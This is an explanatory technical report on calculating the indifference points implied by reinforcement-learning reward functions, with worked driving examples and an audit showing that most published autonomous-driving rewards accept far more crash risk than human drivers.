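# Indifference points: testing how much risk a reward function accepts, and comparing it with what people accept

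## How a reward function takes a position on risk

An indifference point is the probability of success at which a risky option and a safe one are worth the same. The idea comes from decision theory, where economists and philosophers use it to measure what people want. It also applies to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves its behaviour by trying things and collecting a numerical reward. The agent's designer writes the rule that determines the reward, and that rule implies an indifference point even if the designer never considered risk. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, proposed calculating that point and comparing it with the level of risk that people accept, to catch badly designed rewards.

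Their example is a self-driving car with three possible outcomes: it stays parked, sets off and reaches its destination, or sets off and crashes halfway. Presumably everyone with a stake ranks arriving first and crashing last. But setting off brings some chance of each, and the ranking doesn't determine how likely a crash must be before parking is the better choice. Human drivers judge this by feel, as when they see a snowstorm and decide to stay home. With a reward function, the threshold can be calculated from the rewards assigned to the three outcomes.

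### From rewards to lotteries

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in some state (for a car, roughly where it is, how fast it is going and what is around it) and takes an action, which leads to a new state. A policy is the agent's way of acting: for every state, it gives a probability for each available action. A trajectory is one complete run of the task, such as a single drive from start to finish. The reward function R assigns a number to each step, based on the state s, the action a and the state that follows. The sum of those numbers along a trajectory τ is its return, G:

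G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … and so on to the last step.

Many authors also discount rewards that arrive later. For instance, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Knox and colleagues leave out the discount, as is usual when defining a task with a natural end, so the return is a plain sum of rewards.

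One policy can produce many trajectories, because traffic varies and the policy itself may involve chance. Reinforcement-learning algorithms search for policies that raise the expected return, which is the average of the trajectories' returns, weighted by each trajectory's probability. In decision theory, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, so a policy amounts to a lottery over trajectories. Scoring policies by expected return therefore means scoring lotteries, including ones the designer never considered.

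Knox, in the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, makes this concrete with round numbers. Arriving has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50, which is the order most people would choose. Now take a policy that arrives on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10%. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, and 4 beats 0. An agent that maximises this reward would sooner crash on one trip in ten than leave the car parked. The two options break even when the probability of arriving is 5/6, so the reward function tolerates a crash on up to one trip in six. (To say that a reward function "prefers" or "tolerates" something is shorthand for this kind of sum.)

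### Why the indifference point exists

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences among lotteries behave like an expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists their four conditions, or axioms. Among them, completeness requires that the person either prefers one of any two lotteries or considers them equally good. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same chance of some third outcome leaves the preference between them unchanged. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin with the same odds that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

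Continuity is the axiom that matters most here. Take three outcomes in strict order: a worst, a middle and a best. Continuity holds that there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which the person is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. Bowling and colleagues describe this as a break-even point. It is the indifference point of the test, with staying parked in the middle. (Notation varies. In the Stanford entry p is the chance of the worse outcome, and in Knox and colleagues it is the chance of the better one.)

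Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some function assigns each outcome a number, its utility, such that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility. The outcomes can be anything, including whole trajectories. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) treats trajectories as the outcomes and adds another axiom, additivity, which roughly requires that what has already happened on a trajectory does not change the trade-offs among the ways it might continue. A trajectory's utility is then a sum of per-step rewards, also called its return.

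The theorem holds in both directions, so anything that ranks lotteries by expected return satisfies continuity. In the lecture's example, the drive is a certain crash worth −50 at p = 0 and a certain arrival worth 10 at p = 1. Expected return rises in a straight line between them, so it equals 0, the value of staying parked, at exactly one value of p. This depends on the value of staying parked being strictly between the other two. If a reward function scored a crash above staying parked, and arrival higher still, driving would rank above staying parked however likely the crash.

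It is less clear whether people's preferences are continuous. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10, but the Stanford entry points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson replies on behalf of those who reject continuity that taking such risks does not make it irrational to refuse them, and that people may not think of the danger when they cross. The objection also has a social version, in which the worst outcome is human extinction and the best is only slightly better than an already excellent status quo.

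Stefánsson nonetheless finds the objection hard to limit. Suppose outcomes are ranked from best to worst with small gaps between them, and continuity holds for any three neighbouring outcomes. Suppose also that a slightly higher chance of the good prize can always make up for a bad prize one step worse. Then one can start with a harmless gamble among the top three outcomes and make the bad prize worse one step at a time, raising the chance of the good prize to compensate. By the last step, the person is willing to give up the second-best outcome for a gamble that might end in the worst. To block this conclusion, one has to classify some outcomes as catastrophic and deny that better odds can compensate for them.

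An ordinary reward function cannot express that kind of threshold. Even with a crash penalty of −1,000,000 and arrival still worth 10, it accepts about one crash in 100,000 trips, and no finite penalty reduces that rate to zero. A designer who wants an absolute limit needs a different kind of objective, such as maximising one reward while keeping the expected sum of a second above some minimum. Bowling and colleagues show that such objectives can violate continuity, in which case there may be no break-even point to calculate.

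### What changes p and what leaves it alone

Decision theorists originally used indifference points to discover utilities. In the Stanford entry's example, a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam is exactly as attractive as Bangkok, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the utility scale. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75, and if they are 1 and 5, Bangkok is 4. The traveller's preferences determine the proportions, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. To test a reward function, we reverse the procedure by starting with the numbers it assigns and solving for the probability.

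For the same reason, p stays the same when we multiply every return by a positive number a and add a constant b. The value of staying parked changes in the same way, and so does the expected return of the drive, because its two probabilities sum to 1, so two options that were equal stay equal. With a = 4 and b = 7, for example, the lecture's returns become 47 for arriving, 7 for staying parked and −193 for crashing, and the break-even probability is still 5/6.

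So the size of a collision penalty alone doesn't show how much risk a reward function accepts. If staying parked earns 0, a reward function that gives −1,000 for a collision and 5,000 for arriving accepts far more risk than one that gives −10 for a collision and 1 for arriving.

The invariance holds for whole returns, which can mislead designers because they write rewards per step. Multiplying every step's reward by a positive number is harmless, but adding a constant to every step can change how much risk the reward function accepts, unless all possible trajectories have the same length, as Knox notes in the lecture. Suppose an arrival takes 100 steps, a crash comes after 50, and a car that stays parked ends its run at once. Adding 0.1 to each step raises the return for arriving from 10 to 20 and for crashing from −50 to −45, and leaves the return for staying parked at 0. The break-even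 probability of arriving drops from 83% to 69%, so the tolerated crash rate rises from 17% to 31%.

Some per-step changes are safe, such as potential shaping, a standard way of adding hints that speed up learning. As Skalse and colleagues define it, the designer assigns a number Φ to each state, with zero for states that end the task, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each step's reward. Over a complete trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(starting state). The total for every trajectory from the same start shifts by the same amount, so p doesn't change, provided that staying parked also counts as ending the task.

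### Neutral about return, cautious or reckless about crashes

An agent that maximises expected return is risk-neutral, and it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from that. The neutrality concerns return. A guaranteed return of 4 and an even chance of −16 or 24 are worth the same to such an agent, because both average 4. But return is a unit the designer made up. Passengers and pedestrians care about arrivals and crashes, and measured in those terms the same agent can be timid or wildly reckless. It depends on how far apart the designer set the outcomes. Keep arrival at 10 and staying parked at 0, and vary only the penalty:

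| Return for a crash | Break-even probability of arriving | Highest tolerated crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1/3 | 2 trips in 3 |
| −50 | 5/6 | 1 trip in 6 |
| −990 | 99/100 | 1 trip in 100 |

All three reward functions produce agents that are risk-neutral about return. They also put the outcomes in the same order, so comparing how they rank outcomes that are certain would not distinguish them.

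Economists traditionally explain human caution in much the same way. Someone who values a second thousand dollars less than the first will turn down an even bet on a thousand dollars, even without a separate dislike of risk. Stefánsson and Bradley, in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, describe this as the orthodox treatment, which reduces attitudes to risk to desires about concrete outcomes. Critics object that it conflates two kinds of attitude and commits people to attitudes that reason does not require. Some of them would represent risk attitudes with a function separate from utility and probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

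Whoever is right about people, standard reinforcement learning follows the orthodox pattern. The agent has no separate setting for caution, so the designer has to build any caution into the rewards. But researchers have also studied risk-sensitive objectives, such as average return minus a penalty for variance. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the variance penalty is large enough, the agent does best by choosing the number it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. An indifference point calculated from expected return alone would be wrong for such an agent.

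### The third of eight checks

The test is the third of eight "sanity checks" that Knox and colleagues propose for reward functions. In the second, the designer checks whether the reward function ranks certain outcomes as people do, for instance by confirming that a crash scores below staying parked. The lecture's reward function would pass that check even though it accepts a crash on every tenth trip, the kind of fault the third check is meant to expose. Knox and colleagues treat a failure on any of the first five checks as a problem with the reward function, but a failure on any of the last three, which concern redundant terms, design by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the task, as only a warning.

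To apply the third check, the designer first picks a safe default, an outcome the agent can get for certain, usually by doing nothing or carrying on as normal. The designer then picks two possible outcomes of departing from that default, one a success and the other a failure. Besides driving, Knox and colleagues suggest a video game in which a single action is sure to finish the level. The agent can take that action now, or go after extra points and risk running out of time and dying. The returns of the three trajectories determine p and the implied risk tolerance, which is the highest probability of failure at which taking the risk still beats the safe default. The check doesn't require training an agent, and it works just as well on a reward function that an algorithm learned from data.

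*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes ways to adjust an agent's rewards so that it has no incentive to influence some event, such as humans switching it off. Despite the similar name, these methods are unrelated to the indifference-point check.

The check compares the risk tolerance implied by the reward function with an acceptable risk level derived from people. Where the two disagree, Knox and colleagues recommend changing the reward function to match the human level.

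## Calculating an indifference point

Calculating an indifference point takes little arithmetic. Most of the judgement is in choosing three trajectories and deciding how much reward each one gets, and these choices can change the result considerably.

### The procedure

Knox and colleagues work with three trajectories, A, B and C, in order from worst to best.

1. Choose a failed gamble A, a safe default B and a successful gamble C. For driving, these are the halfway crash, the parked car and the arrival.
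2. Add up the rewards along each trajectory to get the returns G(A), G(B) and G(C).
3. Check that G(A) is lower than G(B), and that G(B) is lower than G(C).
4. Find the probability of success p at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as the default.

Step 2 requires only how long the drive takes, how far the car goes and how often each reward or penalty applies, not a full list of states and actions. For example, if a reward function deducts 0.01 per step and a step lasts 0.2 seconds, a four-second drive loses 0.2. Knox and colleagues assume that, while things go well, the car incurs no unnecessary penalties and collects the most positive reward available. These assumptions raise the total reward for driving, so a reward function looks somewhat more tolerant of crashes than it would if the drive were slow or clumsy. They still seem reasonable, because training pushes an agent towards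 those same high rewards.

Step 4 sets the certain return of the default equal to the expected return of the gamble:

G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))

The same equation also gives the odds, meaning the number of successes needed for each failure:

p / (1 − p) = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(B))

The top of this fraction is what a failure loses compared with the default, and the bottom is what a success gains.

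For Knox's lecture example, the formula gives p = (0 + 50) / (10 + 50) = 0.833, the same 5/6 as before. A crash loses 50 and an arrival gains 10, so five arrivals make up for one crash. The lottery with a 10% chance of crashing has nine arrivals per crash, so it beats parking. The lecture presents this as a mismatch with the human ordering, which puts such a gamble below staying parked.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example to introduce a different measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares how a person and the reward function rank pairs of options. With no ties, the score is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. Arriving, parking and crashing make three pairs, all in agreement, so the score is 1. Adding the 90/10 lottery makes six pairs. If the person would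 rather park than take that lottery, one pair disagrees and the score drops to 4/6, or 0.67. Replacing it with a lottery that has a 20% chance of crashing would bring the score back to 1, because that lottery's expected return is −2, below parking. The coefficient therefore depends on which lotteries are in the sample, while p is the exact point at which the reward function's ranking flips.

### When the ranking fails

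The formula returns a number even when the three outcomes are in the wrong order, so the check in step 3 has to come first.

Another example in the lecture has a reward function that gives +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes has a return of 3, and a parked car has a return of 0. If a full trip takes eight steps, arriving returns 8 and the formula gives (0 − 3) / (8 − 3) = −0.6, which isn't a valid probability. Driving has a higher expected return than parking even if every trip ends in a halfway crash. Most of the published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined have the same flaw.

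The opposite failure occurs when the default has a higher return than success. If parking returned 20 in the first lecture example, p would be 70/60, or 1.17, and the car would stay parked even if it were certain to arrive. This could happen if a reward function gave a small bonus for every step without a collision, because a parked car can keep collecting it.

Swapping the rewards for success and failure is a less obvious error, because the formula still gives a plausible probability. If a crash returned 10 and an arrival −50, with parking still at 0, the formula would give 0.167, but the reward function would favour driving only when the chance of arriving was *below* 0.167.

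### From a probability to kilometres per collision

The value of p applies to a whole trip. A 1% chance of crashing means one thing on a drive to the corner shop and another on a drive across a country, and statistics on human driving usually count crashes by distance. Knox and colleagues therefore convert p into kilometres per collision:

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

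At the indifference point there are p / (1 − p) arrivals for every crash, and each arrival covers the full trip. The 0.5 accounts for the drive that ends in the crash, which covers half a trip because trajectory A crashes halfway.

Their worked example has returns of −10 for a crash, −5 for parking and 10 for arriving, on a trip of 1 km. This gives p = (−5 + 10) / (10 + 10) = 0.25, so the indifference point is one arrival for every three crashes. For each crash, the car drives 0.33 km on successful trips and 0.5 km on the failed trip, which makes 0.83 km per collision. The lecture doesn't specify a trip length, but if its trips were 10 km long, five arrivals per crash would mean 55 km per collision.

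The 0.5 makes little difference for strict reward functions. At p = 0.999 the car completes 999 trips per crash, so another half trip is negligible. For lax reward functions it can be most of the result, as in the 1 km example, where it contributes 0.5 km of the 0.83 km. It also keeps the result from falling below half a trip per collision, since a car that crashes on every trip still gets halfway each time. A designer who expects crashes to come earlier or later can replace 0.5 with another fraction of the route, but then has to recalculate G(A), because the car will have collected a different amount of reward by the time it crashes.

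### A shortcut when the reward is per kilometre

Many driving reward functions reward distance covered, and for these the calculation reduces to one division. This derivation is original to this report, but it uses only the two formulas above.

Suppose a reward function pays r for each kilometre, deducts C for a crash and gives a parked car 0. (C is now the cost of a crash, no longer the successful trajectory.) For a trip of L kilometres, the returns are:

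- arriving: rL
- crashing halfway: rL/2 − C
- parking: 0

Compared with parking, a crash loses C − rL/2 and an arrival gains rL. The odds at the indifference point are therefore

p / (1 − p) = (C − rL/2) / (rL) = C/(rL) − 0.5

Adding 0.5 and multiplying by L gives

kilometres per collision = C/r

The result doesn't depend on the trip length or on where along the route the crash happens, because both cancel. We can also reach it without the algebra, since a car that receives a reward of r per kilometre must drive C/r kilometres to offset a crash penalty of C. If the reward is 1 per kilometre and the crash penalty is 100, the indifference point is one collision per 100 km.

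The ranking fails when the reward for the first half of the trip exceeds the crash penalty, which happens when C/r is less than half the trip length. If C/r is 100 km, the ranking fails for any trip longer than 200 km. On a 300 km trip, a car that crashes halfway gains 150 and loses 100, so it scores 50 more than a parked car and no p exists. This reward function still doesn't accept crashes at every rate, because a drive that crashes after 50 km scores below parking. Crashing halfway on every 300 km trip means one collision per 150 km, which is safer than the reward function's limit of one per 100 km. C/r is therefore still worth calculating for rewards of this type when p can't be.

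### What a parked car earns

Parking often has a negative return, but the shortcut assumes that it is zero. Many reward functions deduct a little at every step to encourage faster trips. A parked car accumulates these deductions until the time limit, and may then receive a further penalty for running out of time. Knox and colleagues include these penalties in the return for parking. The table shows the effect on the lecture example, with the reward for arriving fixed at 10, the reward for crashing at −50 and the trip length at 10 km.

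| Return for parking | p | Highest tolerated crash rate | Kilometres per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.917 | 8% | 115 |
| 0 | 0.833 | 17% | 55 |
| −10 | 0.667 | 33% | 25 |
| −30 | 0.333 | 67% | 10 |
| −50 | 0 | 100% | 5 |

A time-out penalty of 10 doubles the crash rate at the indifference point, even though the collision penalty is the same. If the two penalties are equal, crashing on every trip scores no worse than waiting.

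This makes the implied risk tolerance depend on the time limit, because a deduction at every step adds up to twice as much when the limit is twice as long. Knox and colleagues suspect that most of the limits in the papers they reviewed exist to make training feasible and aren't part of the task. If so, part of the implied risk tolerance is an accident of the training set-up. In one paper the task was highway driving with a minimum speed of 40 km/h, where stopping would have been dangerous, so Knox and colleagues assumed that the alternative was not deploying the car, for a return of 0.

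The designer has to decide what staying parked means in practice. A negative return may be right if a passenger is standing on the kerb and missing an appointment, but it is harder to justify if the car is in a garage and nobody needs it.

### How long the trip is

Trip length cancels out when the reward is per kilometre. But when the car is rewarded only at the goal, the returns, and therefore p, are the same for any trip length, so the kilometres per collision grow in proportion to the distance. The table compares the lecture's reward function, treated as rewarding the car only at the end, with one that gives 1 per kilometre and deducts 100 for a crash.

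| Trip length | 10 for arriving, −50 for a crash | 1 per kilometre, −100 for a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | p = 0.833, 5.5 km per collision | p = 0.990, 100 km per collision |
| 10 km | p = 0.833, 55 km per collision | p = 0.905, 100 km per collision |
| 100 km | p = 0.833, 550 km per collision | p = 0.333, 100 km per collision |
| 300 km | p = 0.833, 1,650 km per collision | no p, but C/r is still 100 km |

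Risk tolerance is constant per trip when the reward is given at the goal, and constant per unit of distance when it is given per kilometre. Either p or kilometres per collision can therefore fully describe a reward function only if the trip length is also stated.

A reward for progress can behave in either way. One candidate that Knox and colleagues discuss measures progress as a share of the route, so the reward adds up to 1 over any complete trip. The car receives this reward gradually, but it receives less per kilometre on a long trip than on a short one. Doubling the trip length halves r and so doubles C/r.

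This matters most when a designer tests a car on short routes and then uses the same reward function for long ones. If a paper doesn't give enough information to calculate its route length, Knox and colleagues assume 1 km. They invite readers to try other assumptions but expect their qualitative results to hold.

### Discounting

The calculations so far add up rewards at full value. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms discount later rewards, and discounting can completely change the indifference point, even over a drive of a few minutes.

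A discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds are both common in research on driving. Knox calculates in the lecture that, with these values, a reward keeps 10% of its value after 22.9 seconds, 1% after 45.8 seconds and 0.1% after 68.7 seconds. A minute is 600 steps, and 0.99⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.0024, so a collision penalty of 100 that is 60 seconds away counts as about 0.24.

Whether discounting makes an agent more reckless depends on when the rewards arrive. Suppose a reward function gives 1 per kilometre and deducts 100 for a crash, and the car drives at 60 km/h. Without discounting, the car has to cover 100 km to offset the crash penalty. With discounting, a car that sets off immediately and crashes after about 64 seconds, just over a kilometre into the trip, already scores higher than one that stays parked. This is because it collects the early rewards at nearly full value, while the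 penalty is discounted to almost nothing. On a 10 km trip, the halfway crash comes after five minutes, so crashing scores higher than staying parked, the ranking fails, and no p exists.

The effect reverses if the reward comes only at the goal. Suppose that in the lecture example the crash comes after 60 seconds and the arrival after 120. Discounting shrinks the penalty of 50 to 0.12 and the reward of 10, which comes a minute later, to about 0.00006. It then takes roughly 2,080 arrivals, instead of five, to make up for one crash, and p rises from 0.833 to 0.9995.

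The length of a time step matters as much as the discount factor. Two of the papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed used a discount factor of 0.99, but one had steps of 33 milliseconds and the other had steps of 2 seconds. A penalty one minute in the future keeps 74% of its value with the 2-second steps and about a hundred-millionth with the 33-millisecond steps.

Knox and colleagues nonetheless leave out discounting when they apply the test, although nearly all the papers they reviewed use it. The lecture explains why by distinguishing two discount factors. The problem's factor is part of the task's definition and determines what counts as a good policy. The algorithm's factor is a setting that makes learning more stable but moves the training objective further from the task. For tasks with a natural end, the lecture recommends no discounting in the definition, partly because people don't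 evaluate outcomes that way. An undiscounted p therefore describes the task as the designer wrote it. Recalculating p with the algorithm's factor gives a rough idea of how much risk tolerance training will encourage, and a large gap between the two values is itself a warning.

### Testing a learned reward model

Engineers often train a model to predict reward, for example from people's choices between pairs of trajectories, instead of writing the reward function by hand. To calculate p for a learned model, one constructs the three trajectories, runs the model on every step and adds up its outputs for each trajectory. The rest of the procedure is the same.

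The calculation is worth doing because a model can fit its training data perfectly and still have almost any indifference point. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training objective that rewards a model for giving the preferred trajectory in each pair the higher return. The paper proves that, with error-free labels and in the limit where only the order counts, a reward function is optimal exactly when it orders every pair correctly. If the pairs contain only arriving, parking and crashing, a model with returns of 10, 0 and −5 is as good by this standard as one with 10, 0 and −990, even though their tolerated crash rates differ greatly.

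The more common Bradley–Terry method also estimates how far apart the returns are, but from inconsistency in people's choices. It assumes that a person picks trajectory 1 over trajectory 2 with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)), so choices are more consistent when the gap in return is larger. Suppose people choose arriving over parking 88% of the time and parking over crashing 99.9% of the time. The estimated gaps are then about 2.0 and 6.9, so p is 6.9/8.9, or 0.78, and the tolerated crash rate is 22%. That figure comes entirely from how often people disagreed or made mistakes, since nobody in this example expressed a view about risk. As Skalse and colleagues note, the inference depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

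Demonstrations of good driving can leave even more of the reward function undetermined. Suppose one particular manoeuvre in a simulator leads to a crash 10% of the time and to an arrival otherwise. Rewards of 10 for arriving and −50 for crashing average 4, the same as a reward of 4 for either outcome. An expert who maximises expected return would behave identically under both reward functions, so no number of demonstrations in that simulator could tell them apart. But if parking earns 0, the first has an indifference point of 0.833, while under the second a certain crash scores higher than parking. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result, and show that a reward function learned in one environment may be essentially unconstrained wherever another environment behaves differently. Choices between lotteries don't have this weakness, because they also prove that a complete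 set of such choices determines the returns up to scale and a constant, which is enough to calculate p.

The trajectories are easiest to construct when the model is a weighted sum of a few measurable features. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) train such models without running a simulator. They describe each imagined trajectory only by its feature totals, which they draw at random from plausible ranges, and then collect preferences between pairs. Many of these trajectories may be physically impossible, but in tests on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and highway driving, the method matched or beat methods that learn from real trajectories. The preferences came from a known reward function or a language model, so the tests don't show how well people would judge such abstract descriptions.

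Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use imagined trajectories to learn rewards and don't calculate indifference points, but their format suits this test. Suppose a model has learned weights of 1 per kilometre, −0.5 per minute and −100 per collision, and the trip is 10 km at 60 km/h. Arriving takes ten minutes and returns 10 − 5 = 5. Crashing halfway returns 5 − 2.5 − 100 = −97.5. If a parked car ends its run at once and returns 0, p is 97.5/102.5, or 0.951, and the car must average 200 km per collision to break even with staying parked. The shortcut gives the same answer, because each kilometre takes a minute and so returns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and 100/0.5 = 200.

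The calculation takes more work for a neural network that scores raw states, because it requires complete sequences instead of feature totals. One way to produce a sequence with a crash is to record an ordinary drive and simulate a collision at its midpoint. If the training data contained few collisions, the model's output for one may be little better than a guess, and p depends directly on that output. It is safer to build several versions of each trajectory, with different speeds, roads and kinds of impact, and look at the range of p across them. If the crash scores higher than parking in even a few versions, the average p is a poor guide to what the model rewards.

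## What the test found in rewards for autonomous driving

Knox and colleagues applied the test to published research on self-driving cars. Every reward function for which they could do the calculation accepted at least as much risk as they estimated for a drunk teenage driver.

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. These included all 13 they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six from respected venues that focus on driving. They arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run, so they got the missing details of the other nine from those papers' authors.

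Knox and colleagues could calculate returns for nine of the ten papers in the close study. The tenth, by Huegle and colleagues (2019), describes a task in which collisions appear to be impossible. Seven of the nine reward functions give a higher return to a car that crashes halfway than to one that stays parked, so they have no indifference point. The other two have one. Knox and colleagues didn't calculate returns for the nine papers outside the close study, but from reading them they expect a similar proportion to fail the test.

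### Seven rewards that favour a certain crash

The seven reward functions come from papers by Dosovitskiy (2017), Jaritz and Liang (both 2018), Chen and Min (both 2019), and Toromanoff and Wang (both 2020), each with colleagues. Knox and colleagues published the returns in the table. The last column is this report's calculation of how far the car has to drive to regain the return it loses by crashing.

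| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Arriving | Driving that offsets the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | 2 m |
| Jaritz, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | no crash penalty |
| Liang, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | 31 m |
| Chen, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | 1 m |
| Min, 2019 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | 7 m |
| Toromanoff, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | under 1 m |
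| Wang, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 | 111 m |

Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote their reward function for CARLA, a driving simulator they introduced in the same paper. The function gives 1 for each metre of progress. On a 1 km trip, a car that crashes halfway has already collected 500, plus 3 for speeding up from 0 to 60 km/h. It then loses 2 for ending up outside its lane and 0.00002 for a total wreck, which equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

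A penalty can look substantial and still be just as weak. Liang and colleagues deduct 100 for hitting another vehicle, but they also add the car's speed in km/h to the reward ten times per second. At 60 km/h the car receives 600 per second, so the collision penalty cancels a sixth of a second of driving. (Most of the 31 m in the table comes from a separate penalty for entering the oncoming lane, which Knox and colleagues assume lasts one second.) By the halfway point of a 1 km trip at that speed, the speed reward has added up to 18,000, but someone who compares the 100 only with the 60 for a single step might well think the penalty is reasonable.

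Another problem with Wang and colleagues' reward function is that it penalizes standing still far more than crashing. It deducts reward whenever the car is slower than its desired speed, so a car that stands still until the six-minute time limit ends up with −3,711, while one that crashes immediately gets −50.

Most of these results don't depend much on the assumed trip length. If parking earns zero reward, a crash halfway through the trip ranks below parking only when the trip is shorter than twice the distance in the last column. That limit is at most about 60 m for every reward function except Wang's, which penalizes standing still so heavily that the crash ranks above parking even on short trips.

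Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards, and all eight described trial and error. They started with a weighted sum of terms and adjusted it until the agent learned to drive acceptably. This procedure selects for rewards that get a car moving in a particular simulator, but it wouldn't show designers that their reward ranks crashing above staying parked.

### The two that passed

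Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross intersections. Their reward function gives 1 for reaching the other side, and deducts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes four seconds and covers six lane widths, or about 20 m. The returns are then:

- arriving: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- crashing halfway: −10 − 0.1 = −10.1
- waiting until the 20-second time limit: −1

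This gives p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.8349. Compared with waiting, a crash lowers the reward by 9.1 and a success raises it by 1.8, so the reward function accepts one crash for about every five successful crossings, or one collision every 0.11 km.

The other reward function comes from LeTS-Drive, a system by Cai and colleagues (2019) for driving through crowds. The function has no positive rewards. The car loses 0.1 for each step of 0.1 seconds and another 0.1 for each step in which it accelerates or brakes. The penalty for a collision is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. Knox and colleagues take the trip to be 40 m, the width of the map, and use the average time of 29.6 seconds from the LeTS-Drive paper, which makes v about 1.35, a walking pace. The return is −31.42 for arriving and −120 for waiting until the two-minute time limit. They report p = 0.9617,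 which comes to 1.02 km per collision.

Knox and colleagues found that even the strictest of the nine reward functions would accept a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver, based on rough estimates from police-reported crashes. That ratio implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision, compared with about 1 km for the car.

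The published LeTS-Drive calculation has an error in an intermediate figure, but its final result is right. Knox and colleagues print the return for crashing as −515.71, which doesn't lead to their value of p. The stated formula gives a collision penalty of 1,000 × (1.83 + 0.5), or about 2,326, and the time and acceleration penalties for half a trip add 15.71, for a return of about −2,342. That return gives p = 0.9617, as published. The printed −515.71 omits the v² term and would give p = 0.82 and only 0.20 km per collision. Anyone who reuses it will make LeTS-Drive look about five times as tolerant of crashes as it is.

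### How much the assumptions matter

Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds, trip lengths and times that the papers didn't report. Changing these assumptions is most informative for the two reward functions that passed. The first and third rows below are the published results, and the others are this report's calculations, each with one assumption changed.

| Reward function and assumption | p | Kilometres per collision |
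|---|---|---|
| Isele, 20-second limit | 0.835 | 0.11 |
| Isele, 60-second limit | 0.651 | 0.05 |
| LeTS-Drive, 120-second limit, crash at walking pace | 0.962 | 1.02 |
| LeTS-Drive, 60-second limit | 0.988 | 3.2 |
| LeTS-Drive, crash at 18 km/h | 0.997 | 11 |
| LeTS-Drive, crash at 50 km/h | 0.9995 | 87 |

Isele and colleagues used the 60-second limit in the second row for intersections where obstacles block the car's view, presumably because the car needs more time to edge forward. The longer limit raises the tolerated crash rate from 17% to 35% at the intersections where the car can see least.

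LeTS-Drive's reward also depends on the penalty for waiting, even to rank basic outcomes correctly. If a parked car's return were 0, parking would score higher than a successful trip, which returns −31.42, and the car would never set off. Knox and colleagues treat the time limit as the end of a run, although Cai and colleagues excluded runs that reached it when updating the agent's value estimates.

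The assumed crash speed affects the result most, changing it by a factor of more than 80. But even with a crash at 50 km/h, ten times LeTS-Drive's average speed, the reward function accepts more than 20 times as much risk as the drunk teenager is estimated to accept. The individual figures are therefore imprecise, but the reward function still seems to accept more risk than human drivers do.

It is harder to say how much the comparison matters. Jaritz and colleagues presented their task as a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues note that it shouldn't be judged by real-world safety standards. The other papers used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, and a researcher may have set a low crash penalty only to help the agent learn. A poor indifference point therefore doesn't show that the reward function's designers would have put a car trained with it on a road.

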